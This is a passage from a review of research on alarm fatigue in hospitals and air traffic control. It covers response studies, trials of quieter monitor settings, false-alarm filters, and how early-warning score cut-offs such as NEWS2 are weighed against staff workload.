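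The Swedish team also tested whether staff confirmed alarms more slowly when alarms were more frequent. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median confirmation time for severe alarms, an effect too small to matter. For less severe alarms, an extra 4.8 an hour added a second. Technical alarms alone ranged from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to about 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship holds across that range, the afternoon peak would add about two seconds for a severe alarm and more than 50 seconds for a less severe one. This is roughly what rationing would look like, with staff letting less urgent alarms wait when they are busy.

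This is weak evidence about fatigue, however. Emergency departments have more alarms when they have more patients, and staff with more patients respond more slowly for reasons unrelated to alarms. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were false, or how many each nurse had heard.

Studies that use the *share* of alarms answered have a different problem, as a simulator experiment shows. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after three mannequins, one of them on a monitor, while also entering test results and taking phone calls. With default settings, the monitor gave 18 alarms and participants answered 69%. For a separate group, the researchers removed seven alarms that needed no action, and participants answered 87% of the remaining 11.

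Participants with fewer alarms had a higher response rate but answered fewer alarms in total. They answered 87% of 11, which is fewer than 10, while participants with the default settings answered 69% of 18, or about 12. Eight alarms needed action in both versions, so participants with the default settings may have answered all eight and ignored only alarms that needed no action. The researchers don't report responses separately for the eight alarms. Participants with fewer alarms did make fewer errors and rated their workload as lower, which is a benefit in itself.

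### Reminders on a doctor's screen

Computer systems in clinics record every warning and what the doctor did with it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used such records to compare two explanations of alert fatigue that people often confuse. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what is relevant. The second is desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to a warning simply because they keep seeing it.

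Overloaded clinicians need fewer useless warnings or less work, whereas changing how a warning looks might be enough for desensitised ones. If overload is the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients and more uninformative warnings should accept a smaller share of the warnings they receive. Desensitisation should instead lead clinicians to accept a new warning often at first and less often over time.

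Ancker and colleagues tested these predictions on 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in a network of clinics in and around New York over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a patient was due for a flu vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings. The researchers could learn little from the drug warnings about what makes acceptance fall, because it was already so close to zero.

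A clinician's acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats (the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year). The number of patients and visits made no difference.

The last result is weak evidence about whether being busy matters, because patients per year is a poor measure of pressure. A doctor who works two frantic days a week can see fewer patients in a year than one who works five calm days. Ancker and colleagues had no data on interruptions or time pressure. Their result therefore need not conflict with the staffing effect in Philadelphia, where the study compared nurses who had one patient with nurses who had several at the same moment.

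The test found little evidence of desensitisation. Of six new reminders that the researchers could follow for at least six months, only one showed an early peak in response and then a decline. It was for flu vaccination, and patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, which could explain the decline. Still, these clinicians were already receiving about 4,000 reminders a year. If they had become desensitised to reminders in general, their response to a new one would have started low and stayed there, which is hard to distinguish from no desensitisation at all. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial by Embi and Leonard (2012), in which doctors' response to a prompt about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

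The study's clearest finding is that clinicians pay little attention to repeated reminders. If a clinician had overridden a reminder once, the chance of overriding it the next time was 88%, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted it. Some of this is surely good judgement. A doctor who decided in March that a patient didn't need a test has no reason to reconsider in May just because the reminder appears again. The researchers did not check whether any of the overrides were wrong, so the study does not show that ignoring repeated reminders harmed patients.

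### Air traffic controllers and the missing cry-wolf effect

Air traffic controllers receive an automatic conflict alert when a computer predicts that two aircraft will come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 of these alerts along with the aircraft's radar tracks. They judged 45% of the alerts false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% across five control centres (the number of centres comes from the same team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009)). The researchers could therefore check whether controllers at centres with a higher share of false alerts responded less often or later.

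Researchers found no cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that they responded more slowly to alerts. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

This is possible because controllers have the same information as the alert. They can see the aircraft on their radar screens, usually notice a conflict developing before the computer reports it, and can tell at a glance when an alert is false. A nurse in another patient's room can't see the child or the monitor. In Philadelphia, the nurse had only a room number and the word "monitor" to go on, and had to stop working and walk there to find out whether the alarm was false. In laboratory experiments, too, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when participants could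 check an alarm, unless they were very busy.

Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two aircraft were hard to picture, controllers relied more on the system to warn them of a conflict but complied less with its warnings, which is a worrying combination. These harder cases are also closer to the position of a nurse outside the room, who cannot easily see the patient.

The conflict alerts were also far more accurate than hospital alarms. Even at the worst centre, 42% of them were true. In the laboratory experiment by Getty, Swets and colleagues, people mostly responded at once to alarms that accurate. There was therefore no reason to expect a cry-wolf effect at these centres, and its absence is weak evidence about a ward where one alarm in a hundred matters. Some air traffic systems would be a harder test. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation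 awareness* (2024) describes a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts classified 313 as false.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from similar observations in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007). They found that most alerts got no response. Many were so brief that the controller must already have dealt with the problem or it must have gone away by itself. Where controllers did act, they had usually done so before the alert. The researchers warned that so many nuisance alerts might desensitise controllers. They recommended several levels of urgency and better algorithms, whereas Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the algorithms substantially.

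The Wickens study is stronger evidence on whether controllers had become desensitised, because it compared centres with different rates of false alerts. But it compared only five centres, and an alert that repeats what the controller already knows may be worth removing even if it does no measurable harm.

### What staff say they do

Interviews and questionnaires can reveal why someone ignores an alarm, which a camera can't. The Swedish researchers interviewed 20 doctors, nurses and assistant nurses in January 2024. Nearly all thought the whole team shared responsibility for alarms, though the nurse probably had the final say. A doctor with ten years' experience said that when the nurse is away, colleagues may not react "because they think it's someone else problem". A nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf.

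Some of them thought that ignoring alarms delayed responses to clinical alarms, while others believed that staff still reacted quickly to the severe ones. The median confirmation time in the logs was 11 seconds, so the second group was probably right about most severe alarms, although the median could be this low even with a few dangerous delays.

Joshi and colleagues had 56 Dutch nurses fill in a questionnaire. Most considered critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went to the baby's room immediately. Most first looked at their handheld device and at other information about the baby. More than half wanted the device to show heart and oxygen traces, which would give them some of the information controllers already have. The researchers think the 23% is consistent with the 26% of alarms that nurses answered within 90 seconds. The similarity may be a coincidence, because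 one figure is a share of nurses and the other a share of alarms. If every nurse went straight to the room for a quarter of the alarms, about 25% of alarms would be answered within 90 seconds, yet perhaps none of the nurses would say they usually go immediately.

The Dutch nurses also did not think they received more alarms than they could handle or that they were slow to respond. But they said they were slower while caring for another baby or preparing drugs, and that they found it stressful not to know whether a colleague was responding. About half wanted alarms to go to a partner nurse at such times. Like the Swedish doctor's remark, this suggests that some delays come from unclear responsibility and would persist even if every alarm were true.

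People do not always report their own behaviour accurately. Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, but in the Philadelphia videos nurses took almost twice as long when family was present. The hospitals differ, so both could be true. Or nurses may feel more pressure to hurry in front of parents, and remember the times when they did. The Dutch researchers noted when a parent was in the room but did not include this in their analysis of response times.

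Self-reports are least useful when alarm fatigue means that a person no longer notices the sound, because people cannot report alarms they did not notice. Someone who says "I ignore most of them" may be ignoring only alarms that need no response, and an interviewer cannot check.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 study of computer alerts, several participants described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared at a bad moment, such as when they opened a patient's record to do something else. But some said that they felt *less* fatigue from alerts of little use. One said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This person might report very little fatigue on a questionnaire, but would probably still miss an important alert.

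## Trials of quieter monitors

Since most alarms need no action, hospitals have tried to reduce their number. The simplest method is to widen the limits, so that a reading must be further from normal before the monitor sounds. Another is to delay the alarm for some seconds, so that it doesn't sound if the reading recovers in time. Staff can also set limits for each patient, replace electrodes before the signal deteriorates, downgrade minor alarms to silent messages, or stop monitoring people who no longer need it.

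Fresh electrodes mainly prevent false alarms and warnings about bad connections, while downgrading alarms and setting individual limits mainly reduce nuisance alarms. Ending monitoring removes every alarm the patient would have set off, including any real ones, so it suits only patients who are very unlikely to have an emergency.

Paine and colleagues also reviewed eight studies of such changes. Each took place in a single hospital, and only two were randomised experiments. Five changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change produced the results.

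### The price of a lower oxygen limit

The clearest evidence comes from a surgical recovery room. In *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia*, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman (1997) randomly assigned 647 patients to an oxygen alarm with a lower limit of either 90% or 85%.

| | Limit of 90% | Limit of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 320 | 327 |
| Alarms | 1,007 | 395 |
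| Share of alarms that were false | 33% | 28% |
| Patients at or below 90% oxygen for over a minute | 11% | 20% |
| Patients at or below 85% oxygen for over a minute | 2% | 6% |

The lower limit cut alarms by 61%, but it also tripled the share of patients whose oxygen stayed at or below 85% for more than a minute (about 19 people compared with 6). The size of the increase is uncertain because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.3 times), but the increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

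An alarm limit can affect a patient's oxygen level only through what staff do. Presumably nurses who heard the alarm at 90% woke a drowsy patient or gave extra oxygen before the reading fell further. If so, they were responding usefully to alarms even though a third were false.

The lower limit spared staff about 50 alarms, of which only about 18 were false, for every extra patient with a long dip in oxygen saturation to 85% or below. Whether having fewer alarms justifies the additional dips depends on how much harm a minute or two of low oxygen does, and the trial measured low oxygen rather than injury or death. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman concluded that they could not recommend 85% as a routine setting.

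The trial provides little evidence on whether a quieter room makes nurses more attentive. The same nurses probably looked after both groups, so any benefit from less noise would have reached both. The nurses also had little alarm fatigue to relieve, since the 90% limit produced only about three alarms per patient and most were true.

Lowering the oxygen limit even slightly can remove many alarms, probably because readings often hover just below the old limit. *An Evidence Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance* (2011) describes a unit at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore where lowering the limit from 90% to 88% cut oxygen alarms by 63%.

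### Waiting before the alarm sounds

Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman also calculated that a 15-second delay would have removed 60% of the alarms for patients with the 90% limit, because most of the dips were short. The lower limit removed almost exactly as many.

Lowering the alarm limit and delaying the alarm carry different risks. Suppose one patient's oxygen drifts down to 87% and stays there for ten minutes, while another's falls from 95% to 70% in a few seconds. A monitor with a limit of 85% and no delay never sounds for the first patient and sounds almost at once for the second. With a limit of 90% and a 15-second delay, it sounds for both, but only 15 seconds after the reading drops below the limit. Paine and colleagues list slower detection of sudden, severe drops as the delay's main theoretical danger. A manufacturer could reduce that danger by shortening the delay as the reading falls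 further.

No patient in the trial had the delay. The calculation assumes that patients' oxygen levels would have followed the same course if nurses had heard the alarm 15 seconds later, which may not be quite true.

A year later the same researchers, Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, compared more settings on recordings from 200 surgical patients. At a limit of 90%, they counted 1,535 alarms, of which 705 were false (*Influence of pulse oximeter settings on the frequency of alarms*, 1998).

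| Change of setting | Fewer alarms |
|---|---|
| Delay of 6 seconds, or averaging over 10 seconds | Almost 50% |
| Delay of 18 seconds, or averaging over 42 seconds | About 82% |
| Limit of 85% | 82% |

Lowering the limit removed fewer false alarms than a delay or averaging that cut total alarms by the same amount. A likely reason is that a slipped sensor can briefly send the reading far below either limit. An 82% cut leaves about 276 alarms, but the recordings contained only 73 real dips to 85% or below. By this rough calculation, nearly three in four of the remaining alarms would have been false, compared with fewer than half at the original limit. The 1997 trial showed no such increase, so the size of the effect probably depends on the patients and equipment.

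With averaging, the oximeter shows the mean of the last several seconds, which smooths out brief dips. A longer averaging time may also mask real swings in a baby's oxygen, according to *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU*, a study of newborn intensive care. A delay does not guarantee quiet either, since the oximeters in the noisy Nairobi newborn unit already waited 15 seconds before sounding.

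### Fresh electrodes and disposable wires

Better connections are the least risky way to reduce alarms because they remove the faults that set alarms off. In a study included in Paine's review, Cvach and colleagues (2013) reported 46% fewer alarms per bed per day after nurses began changing electrodes daily. They did not test whether the drop could be due to chance.

Albert and colleagues (2015) ran the only randomised trial of this approach, on units that monitored heart patients. According to Paine and colleagues, disposable wires produced 29% fewer alarms for a missing signal or for failed or detached leads than reusable wires. Alarms for noisy signals were about equally common with both. This pattern makes sense, since a new wire is less likely to break or work loose but cannot prevent the noise caused by a patient moving. The trial recorded no adverse outcomes, but Paine and colleagues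 list it among the studies with industry funding or involvement.

Fresh electrodes would probably do less for false rhythm alarms, few of which came from poor signals in San Francisco.

### Projects that changed several things at once

Hospitals that compared a unit before and after a whole programme of changes reported the largest reductions in alarms. Whalen and colleagues (2014) described one such programme at Boston Medical Center. *A team-based approach to reducing cardiac monitor alarms* (Dandoy, Davies and colleagues, 2014) covers a 24-bed children's bone marrow transplant unit in Cincinnati. *Monitor alarm fatigue* (Graham and Cvach, 2010) covers a unit for medical patients who needed closer watching than an ordinary ward provides.

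| Project | Main changes | Alarms | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whalen and colleagues | Wider limits, alarms regraded | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in adverse events |
| Dandoy and colleagues | Limits by age and patient, longer delays, daily electrodes, ending monitoring | From 180 to 40 per patient-day | No missed sudden deterioration |
| Graham and Cvach | New defaults, limits set per patient, alarms regraded | 43% fewer critical alarms | Not reported |

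These percentages are not comparable because the hospitals counted different alarms. Replacing a beep with a silent message lowers the count of audible alarms, even if the monitor detects the same events as before.

The Boston project was still a large change for staff. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reported that alarms in a 24-bed heart unit fell from 88,000 a week to 10,000, or from about 520 per bed per day to 60. When the hospital extended the programme to all its medical and surgical units, alarms fell from 1 million a week to 400,000, a proportionally smaller cut of 60%.

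In Cincinnati, the average time between alarms for each patient rose from 8 minutes to 36. Dandoy describes the changes in an interview, *Standardized Approach Markedly Reduces Cardiac Monitor Alarms* (2014). The team raised the delay before a low-oxygen alarm from 5 to 10 seconds after finding that most low readings corrected themselves within that time. Nurses changed the electrodes, which cost about a dollar each, during the child's daily bath, soaking them first so they came off painlessly. Each nurse had spent 20–25 minutes a shift on alarms, and this fell to 10 minutes, including the paperwork for the new routine.

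Staff in Cincinnati carried out all the programme's steps 38% of the time at the start and 95% by the end, and alarms fell over the same months. That makes it more likely that the programme caused the reduction, although a comparison with a unit that didn't use it would have been a better test.

*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), another before-and-after study without a control group, reports that false alarms fell by 54% after intensive-care nurses received training and a manual. But true alarms rose from about 141 to 262, calculated from the published percentages. A manual shouldn't nearly double the number of true alarms, so perhaps the later patients were sicker or the observers judged alarms differently. Either could also explain some of the fall in false alarms.

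Taenzer and colleagues (2010) had the most encouraging results for patients, but they added monitoring instead of reducing it. As Paine and colleagues summarise the study, a ward introduced continuous oxygen monitoring for all its patients, with wide alarm limits and a delay that kept alarms to four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. The researchers also compared the ward with other units over the same period.

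This result may be consistent with the recovery-room trial, where the lower limit replaced a more sensitive alarm. On Taenzer's ward, an alarm with wide limits replaced occasional checks by staff, so it could detect patients who deteriorated between checks. The same insensitive setting can therefore make patients safer on one unit and less safe on another.

### Why individual limits are hard to achieve

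Setting alarm limits for each patient, rather than changing them for everyone, lets a nurse widen them only where it is safe, but nurses often do this late and by too little. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (2017), Fidler, Pelter and colleagues returned to the San Francisco data and examined the 337 patients who had set off heart-rate alarms.

Staff changed the limits for only 51% of these patients, and the median time to the first change was 17.9 hours. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses recommends adjusting limits within an hour of taking over a patient. The median change was 5 beats a minute for the upper limit and 1 for the lower. One nurse lowered a patient's lower limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms in five minutes. The patient's heart rate then hovered just under 48 and set off 41 more alarms in under three hours.

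Overall, the median rate of heart-rate alarms was 0.46 an hour before the first adjustment and 0.65 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nurses adjusted the settings sooner for patients with more frequent alarms, so some of these patients may have been getting worse and might have had even more alarms without the change. But nurses who change a setting and still hear as many alarms have little reason to do it again.

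Larger changes seem to work better. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* includes a project in which Clemenson and Tellson adjusted heart rate and breathing limits by 15%, compared with a change of about 4% to San Francisco's typical upper limit. They reported 43% fewer nonactionable alarms without compromising safety.

Fidler and colleagues suggest several limits, so that a heart rate below 50 beats a minute causes a single beep, one below 43 a warning and one below 35 a crisis alarm. They also want alarms that respond to trends. With a limit of 50, a fall from 90 to 51 sets off no alarm, although it is probably important, whereas a fall from 51 to 49 sets one off.

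*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018) also tested a way to make the decision part of the daily routine, on eight units of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The researchers paired similar units and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would get the new procedure. On weekdays, they gave the charge nurse a sheet listing up to four patients with the most high-grade alarms in the previous four hours, and staff discussed those patients at their daily safety meeting.

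Staff agreed on changes in 62% of the 580 discussions and nearly always carried them out. The most common change was to stop monitoring the child altogether, followed by monitoring only when the child was asleep or unsupervised. Staff chose wider heart-rate limits less often, and longer delays before oxygen alarms less often still.

Children whose alarms were discussed at the meeting had 135 fewer alarms over the next 24 hours. But patients with frequent alarms who were not discussed also had 38 fewer. The researchers had picked both groups when their alarm counts were unusually high, and such peaks tend to pass without help. The difference of 97 alarms a day is therefore a better estimate of the discussions' effect than the full drop of 135.

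The procedure made no clear difference across whole units. Alarms fell by 2 per patient-day relative to the control units, with a confidence interval from 7 fewer to 6 more. This is probably because staff discussed fewer than one patient per unit per day. The units averaged about 17 patients, so 97 fewer alarms for one patient would lower the unit's average by only five or six per patient, too few for the trial to detect reliably.

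### Filters that learn which alarms are false

Software might remove false alarms without anyone adjusting alarm limits. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (2022) reviews 69 publications on such software, most of them aimed at technically false alarms. The most common statistical models were tree-based. These models classify a new alarm using a series of yes-or-no questions learned from past alarms, such as whether the pressure in the artery is still pulsing.

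Such a filter typically estimates the probability that an alarm is false, and someone must still decide how high that probability has to be before the software silences the alarm. The trade-off between noise and missed emergencies therefore remains, although a good filter makes it less severe.

The review reports strong evidence that technology can alleviate alarm fatigue. That seems too confident if it is based on how well software classifies alarms, because better classification does not show that nurses respond better. The review also recommends more work on nuisance alarms, which are harder to recognise from signals alone.

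Testing a filter's safety takes far more data than measuring how many false alarms it removes. In the San Francisco month, the monitors gave 3,352 false alarms for ventricular tachycardia and 12 for true episodes long enough to treat. A filter that silenced 90% of the false alarms would spare staff about 3,000 of them. Letting through all 12 true alarms wouldn't establish that it was safe, because a filter that misses one emergency in five would still do so about 7% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1% of emergencies would take about 300 emergencies without a miss, or roughly two years of data from the same 77 beds. That estimate is optimistic, since the 12 episodes came from only six patients.

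Another option is to let doubtful alarms sound but label them. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) presents software that estimates the chance that an alarm is false from four indicators: the sensor's battery, the age of the electrodes, whether the patient has moved around, and whether they have changed position in bed. Nurses would see the estimate with the notification. The idea is promising because people in laboratory games made better decisions when they saw a probability.

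The estimate has to be right, but Fernandes and colleagues gave all four indicators equal weight instead of learning the weights from real alarms. They report that the labels did not compromise patient safety, but they tested the system in a simulation of four patients. For the man at UMass Memorial who kept removing his oxygen sensor, labeling his alarms as probably false might have been correct for most of the day but made the last hour worse.

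### Response to the remaining alarms, and rare deaths

The main argument for quieter monitors is that staff will respond better to the alarms that remain. Very few studies have measured this. PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise* reports an engineer's impression that staff at the hospital "were keenly listening for alarms" after the change, but he gave no response times. In the mannequin experiment by Shanmugham and colleagues, participants with fewer alarms answered a larger share of them but not a larger number.

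*Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits and switched off unnecessary measurements more often than a control group. They also responded faster and had fewer repeated alarms, but only compared with their own earlier performance, so practice or knowing that researchers were watching could explain those improvements.

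Other results are less encouraging. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) changed the default settings and trained the nurses in a 20-bed intensive care unit, and concluded that these changes were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. In *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 publications from 2019 to August 2025, only eight of them primary studies. They found little direct evidence about how well staff watched over patients afterwards or whether improvements lasted, and no proof that bundles of several changes work better than single ones.

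Safety checks were more common, but most could have detected only frequent harm. Five of the eight studies in Paine's review included one. In the Philadelphia trial, there were no cardiac arrest calls for children after staff had discussed their alarms. There were 26 calls to the rapid response team, but the researchers attributed none of them to the changes. Even if each of the 580 discussions had been about a different child, seeing no arrests would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 200.

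Deaths from unanswered alarms are probably much rarer than that. If one patient in 10,000 died this way and a new alarm setting doubled the risk, a trial would need about 235,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and more if it randomised whole units. The Philadelphia trial had 11,308 patients in total, and the recovery-room trial had 647. None of these studies could have shown whether quieter monitors prevent such deaths or cause them.

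Researchers can instead measure a more common event that precedes serious harm. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman needed only 647 patients to detect a drawback to wider alarm limits because they recorded how many had low oxygen for more than a minute. A hospital that widens its limits could count such patients using data its monitors already collect, and could also measure how quickly staff reach patients whose alarms are real.

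## Models and patient records: setting an early-warning cut-off

A hospital can choose a cut-off for an early-warning score by using a formula from decision theory to weigh the harm of a missed emergency against the burden of a needless call. It can also apply several cut-offs to old patient records and count the emergencies each would have caught and the calls each would have produced. These methods are useful because a hospital can't test every cut-off in a trial large enough to count deaths.

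### The cost rule

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of deteriorating. If nobody calls for help, the expected cost is *p* × C_M, where C_M is the cost of a missed event. If someone calls, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F, where C_F is the cost of a needless call. Calling is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless call, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. A hospital that uses this threshold accepts up to 50 needless calls for each real one.

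The 2% risk applies to patients right at the cut-off, not to the average patient above it. Perhaps 10% of all calls are true alarms, because some of the patients are very ill. Even then, lowering the cut-off would be a mistake if the patients it added had a risk of only 1%.

C_M is also smaller than it first appears, because it should include only the harm that a call would have prevented, and some patients die however quickly a doctor arrives. If the figure of 50 covers all the harm from the event and a call prevents a tenth of it, the ratio falls to 5 and the threshold rises to about 17%.

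### When more calls mean fewer answers

The rule applies to each patient separately, so it leaves out any effect that the number of calls has on how well staff answer them. If frequent calls make staff less responsive, a needless call takes up their time and also makes them less likely to respond to the next emergency.

The earlier example had 1,000 checks, 10 of them on deteriorating patients. The table compares the cut-off used in that example with a stricter one. The response rates are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

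| | Sensitive cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Calls | 108 | About 37 |
| Calls for a deteriorating patient | 9 | 7 |
| Share of calls that staff act on (assumed) | 60% | 95% |
| Deteriorating patients who get help | 5.4 | 6.65 |

With the strict cut-off, the model misses more emergencies, but more patients get help. Staff also act on roughly 35 calls instead of 65, which is about half the work. The sensitive cut-off would help more patients only if staff acted on at least 74% of its calls (6.65 ÷ 9).

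This calculation assumes that staff ignore real and needless calls equally often. But the nurses filmed in Philadelphia answered actionable alarms much faster than other alarms. If staff acted on 60% of all calls but 80% of the real ones, the sensitive cut-off would get help to 7.2 patients and would be the better choice again. So a hospital can set a more sensitive cut-off if its staff can quickly tell which calls matter.

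Nobody has shown that response rates on wards fall as steeply as 95% to 60%. In the larger Philadelphia study, recent alarms had no measurable effect on responses, and the decline among clinicians in New York was mostly in responses to routine reminders, not emergencies.

### How the designers of NEWS2 weighed workload

The original version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, from 2012, treated a score of 3 on any single measurement as equivalent to a total score of 5. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) gives a single extreme value less weight because, in an analysis of a large set of patient records, calling clinicians for such values added 40% to the workload and detected only 3% more adverse outcomes.

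Later data support the decision. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* tested a similar rule with a score for older patients and found that adding the single-value trigger to a cut-off of 5 would produce about 14 extra alarms for each extra event detected, 13 of them false.

Before the score's launch in 2012, members of the group that designed it compared it with 33 others, using almost 200,000 sets of measurements from one British hospital. It triggered the fewest calls for each cardiac arrest, unplanned admission to intensive care or death. The researchers expected about 5% of patients on a typical acute admissions unit to score 5 or more.

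The College also recommends that hospitals have response teams available day and night, with no other clinical duties. This would handle the workload by adding staff instead of raising the cut-off. The College wants hospitals that automate the score to leave the cut-offs unchanged. Automation may still increase the number of calls, because a computer alerts someone every time a score reaches the cut-off, while a nurse with a paper chart can decide that the patient doesn't need a doctor.

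Scoring rules affect workload too. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for patients with type 2 respiratory failure, whose lungs don't clear enough carbon dioxide and who need a lower oxygen target. In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) found that at a cut-off of 5 this scale reduced the workload for these patients by about 11%, but sensitivity by about 10%. If staff used it by mistake for patients without the condition, they risked doubling the workload.

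### Why the usual accuracy figure hides the workload

Researchers usually summarise a score's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than one who doesn't. A perfect score has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues explain why the AUC is a poor guide to a score's usefulness on a ward. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is the same whether one patient in five deteriorates or one in five hundred. It also combines the results for every possible cut-off, including some that no hospital could use because they would produce too many calls.

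They suggest reporting sensitivity together with a measure of workload, such as calls per day or the number needed to evaluate. The latter is the number of patients staff must assess to find one who deteriorates, or 1 ÷ positive predictive value. It is 12 for the sensitive cut-off in the illustration and about 5 for the strict one. Their example compares two imaginary scores:

| | Red score | Blue score |
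|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen cut-off | 85% | 70% |
| Number needed to evaluate | 9 | 3 |
| Calls per 100 patients per day | 16 | 6 |

The red score has the higher AUC, but Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer the blue one because they expect red's 16 calls a day to disrupt the ward and cause alarm fatigue. By the response calculation, blue would help more patients if staff acted on all its calls but on fewer than 82% of red's (70 ÷ 85). Romero-Brufau and colleagues also warn against cutting calls too far, since staff who rarely get one may forget what to do.

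### What neighbouring cut-offs do in real hospitals

Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, applied different cut-offs to 100,362 admissions at the Queen Elizabeth Hospital Birmingham. Staff there recorded NEWS2, but the hospital's alerts still came from an older score, so calls triggered by NEWS2 were unlikely to affect the outcomes. The researchers counted deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care within 24 hours. They excluded patients with a decision not to attempt resuscitation, who accounted for 88% of deaths outside intensive care.

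The accuracy figures in the table are for each patient's first score of the day. The table also shows calls per 100 patients per day, first with a limit of one call per patient per day, then with a call for every high score.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Number needed to evaluate | Calls, one per patient | Calls, every high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 1.2% | 84 | 22.1 | 65.3 |
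| 5 | 46% | 1.9% | 52 | 12.3 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 37% | 3.0% | 34 | 7.1 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 26% | 4.0% | 25 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 18% | 5.0% | 20 | 2.5 | 7.6 |

Each step down in the cut-off catches about 8 to 11% more of the events and raises the number of calls by 60 to 80%. The number needed to evaluate would be misleading on its own, because it falls to an efficient-looking 12 at a cut-off of 10, which catches only 9% of events.

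If each call takes an hour, answering every score of 5 or more would require 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 patients. Limiting calls to one per patient per day would reduce that to 2.6. The one-hour figure comes from a single study of a Dutch surgical ward, so these are rough estimates. Adding the single-value trigger would increase calls by 41%, almost exactly the College's figure.

We can also use the published counts to calculate the risk at each individual score, which the cost rule requires. The last column is the lowest ratio of C_M to C_F at which a call is worthwhile.

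| First score of the day | Patients with that score | Events within 24 hours | Risk | How many times worse a miss must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | 6,541 | 52 | 0.8% | 125 |
| Exactly 6 | 3,428 | 63 | 1.8% | 53 |
| Exactly 7 | 1,729 | 48 | 2.8% | 35 |

(A patient who stayed several days counts once for each day.) If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless call, the rule puts Birmingham's cut-off at 7. A ratio of 125 might be reasonable if every event were a preventable death, but most were admissions to intensive care. On the other hand, a score of 5 calls for an assessment by one doctor or nurse, which takes less staff time than the emergency team called at 7.

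Pankhurst and colleagues don't try to calculate the best cut-off, because there is little evidence on how many lives the calls save. They worry that answering so many calls would take staff away from ward rounds and from patients who report feeling worse. Ward rounds and patients' reports matter because a cut-off of 5 missed more than half of the events at the first check of the day. The researchers would not support using that cut-off for every inpatient at their hospital.

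Results from other places differ. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, studied 362,926 stays at seven American hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. They used the original NEWS and counted deaths on the ward and transfers to intensive care within 24 hours. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* looked at deaths within a day among patients for whom a health professional had requested an ambulance.

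| Setting | Sensitivity at 5 | Positive predictive value at 5 | Sensitivity at 7 | Positive predictive value at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | 46% | 1.9% | 26% | 4.0% |
| Yale New Haven | 52% | 9.5% | 32% | 19.1% |
| Ambulance requests | 62% | 1.4% | 39% | 1.9% |

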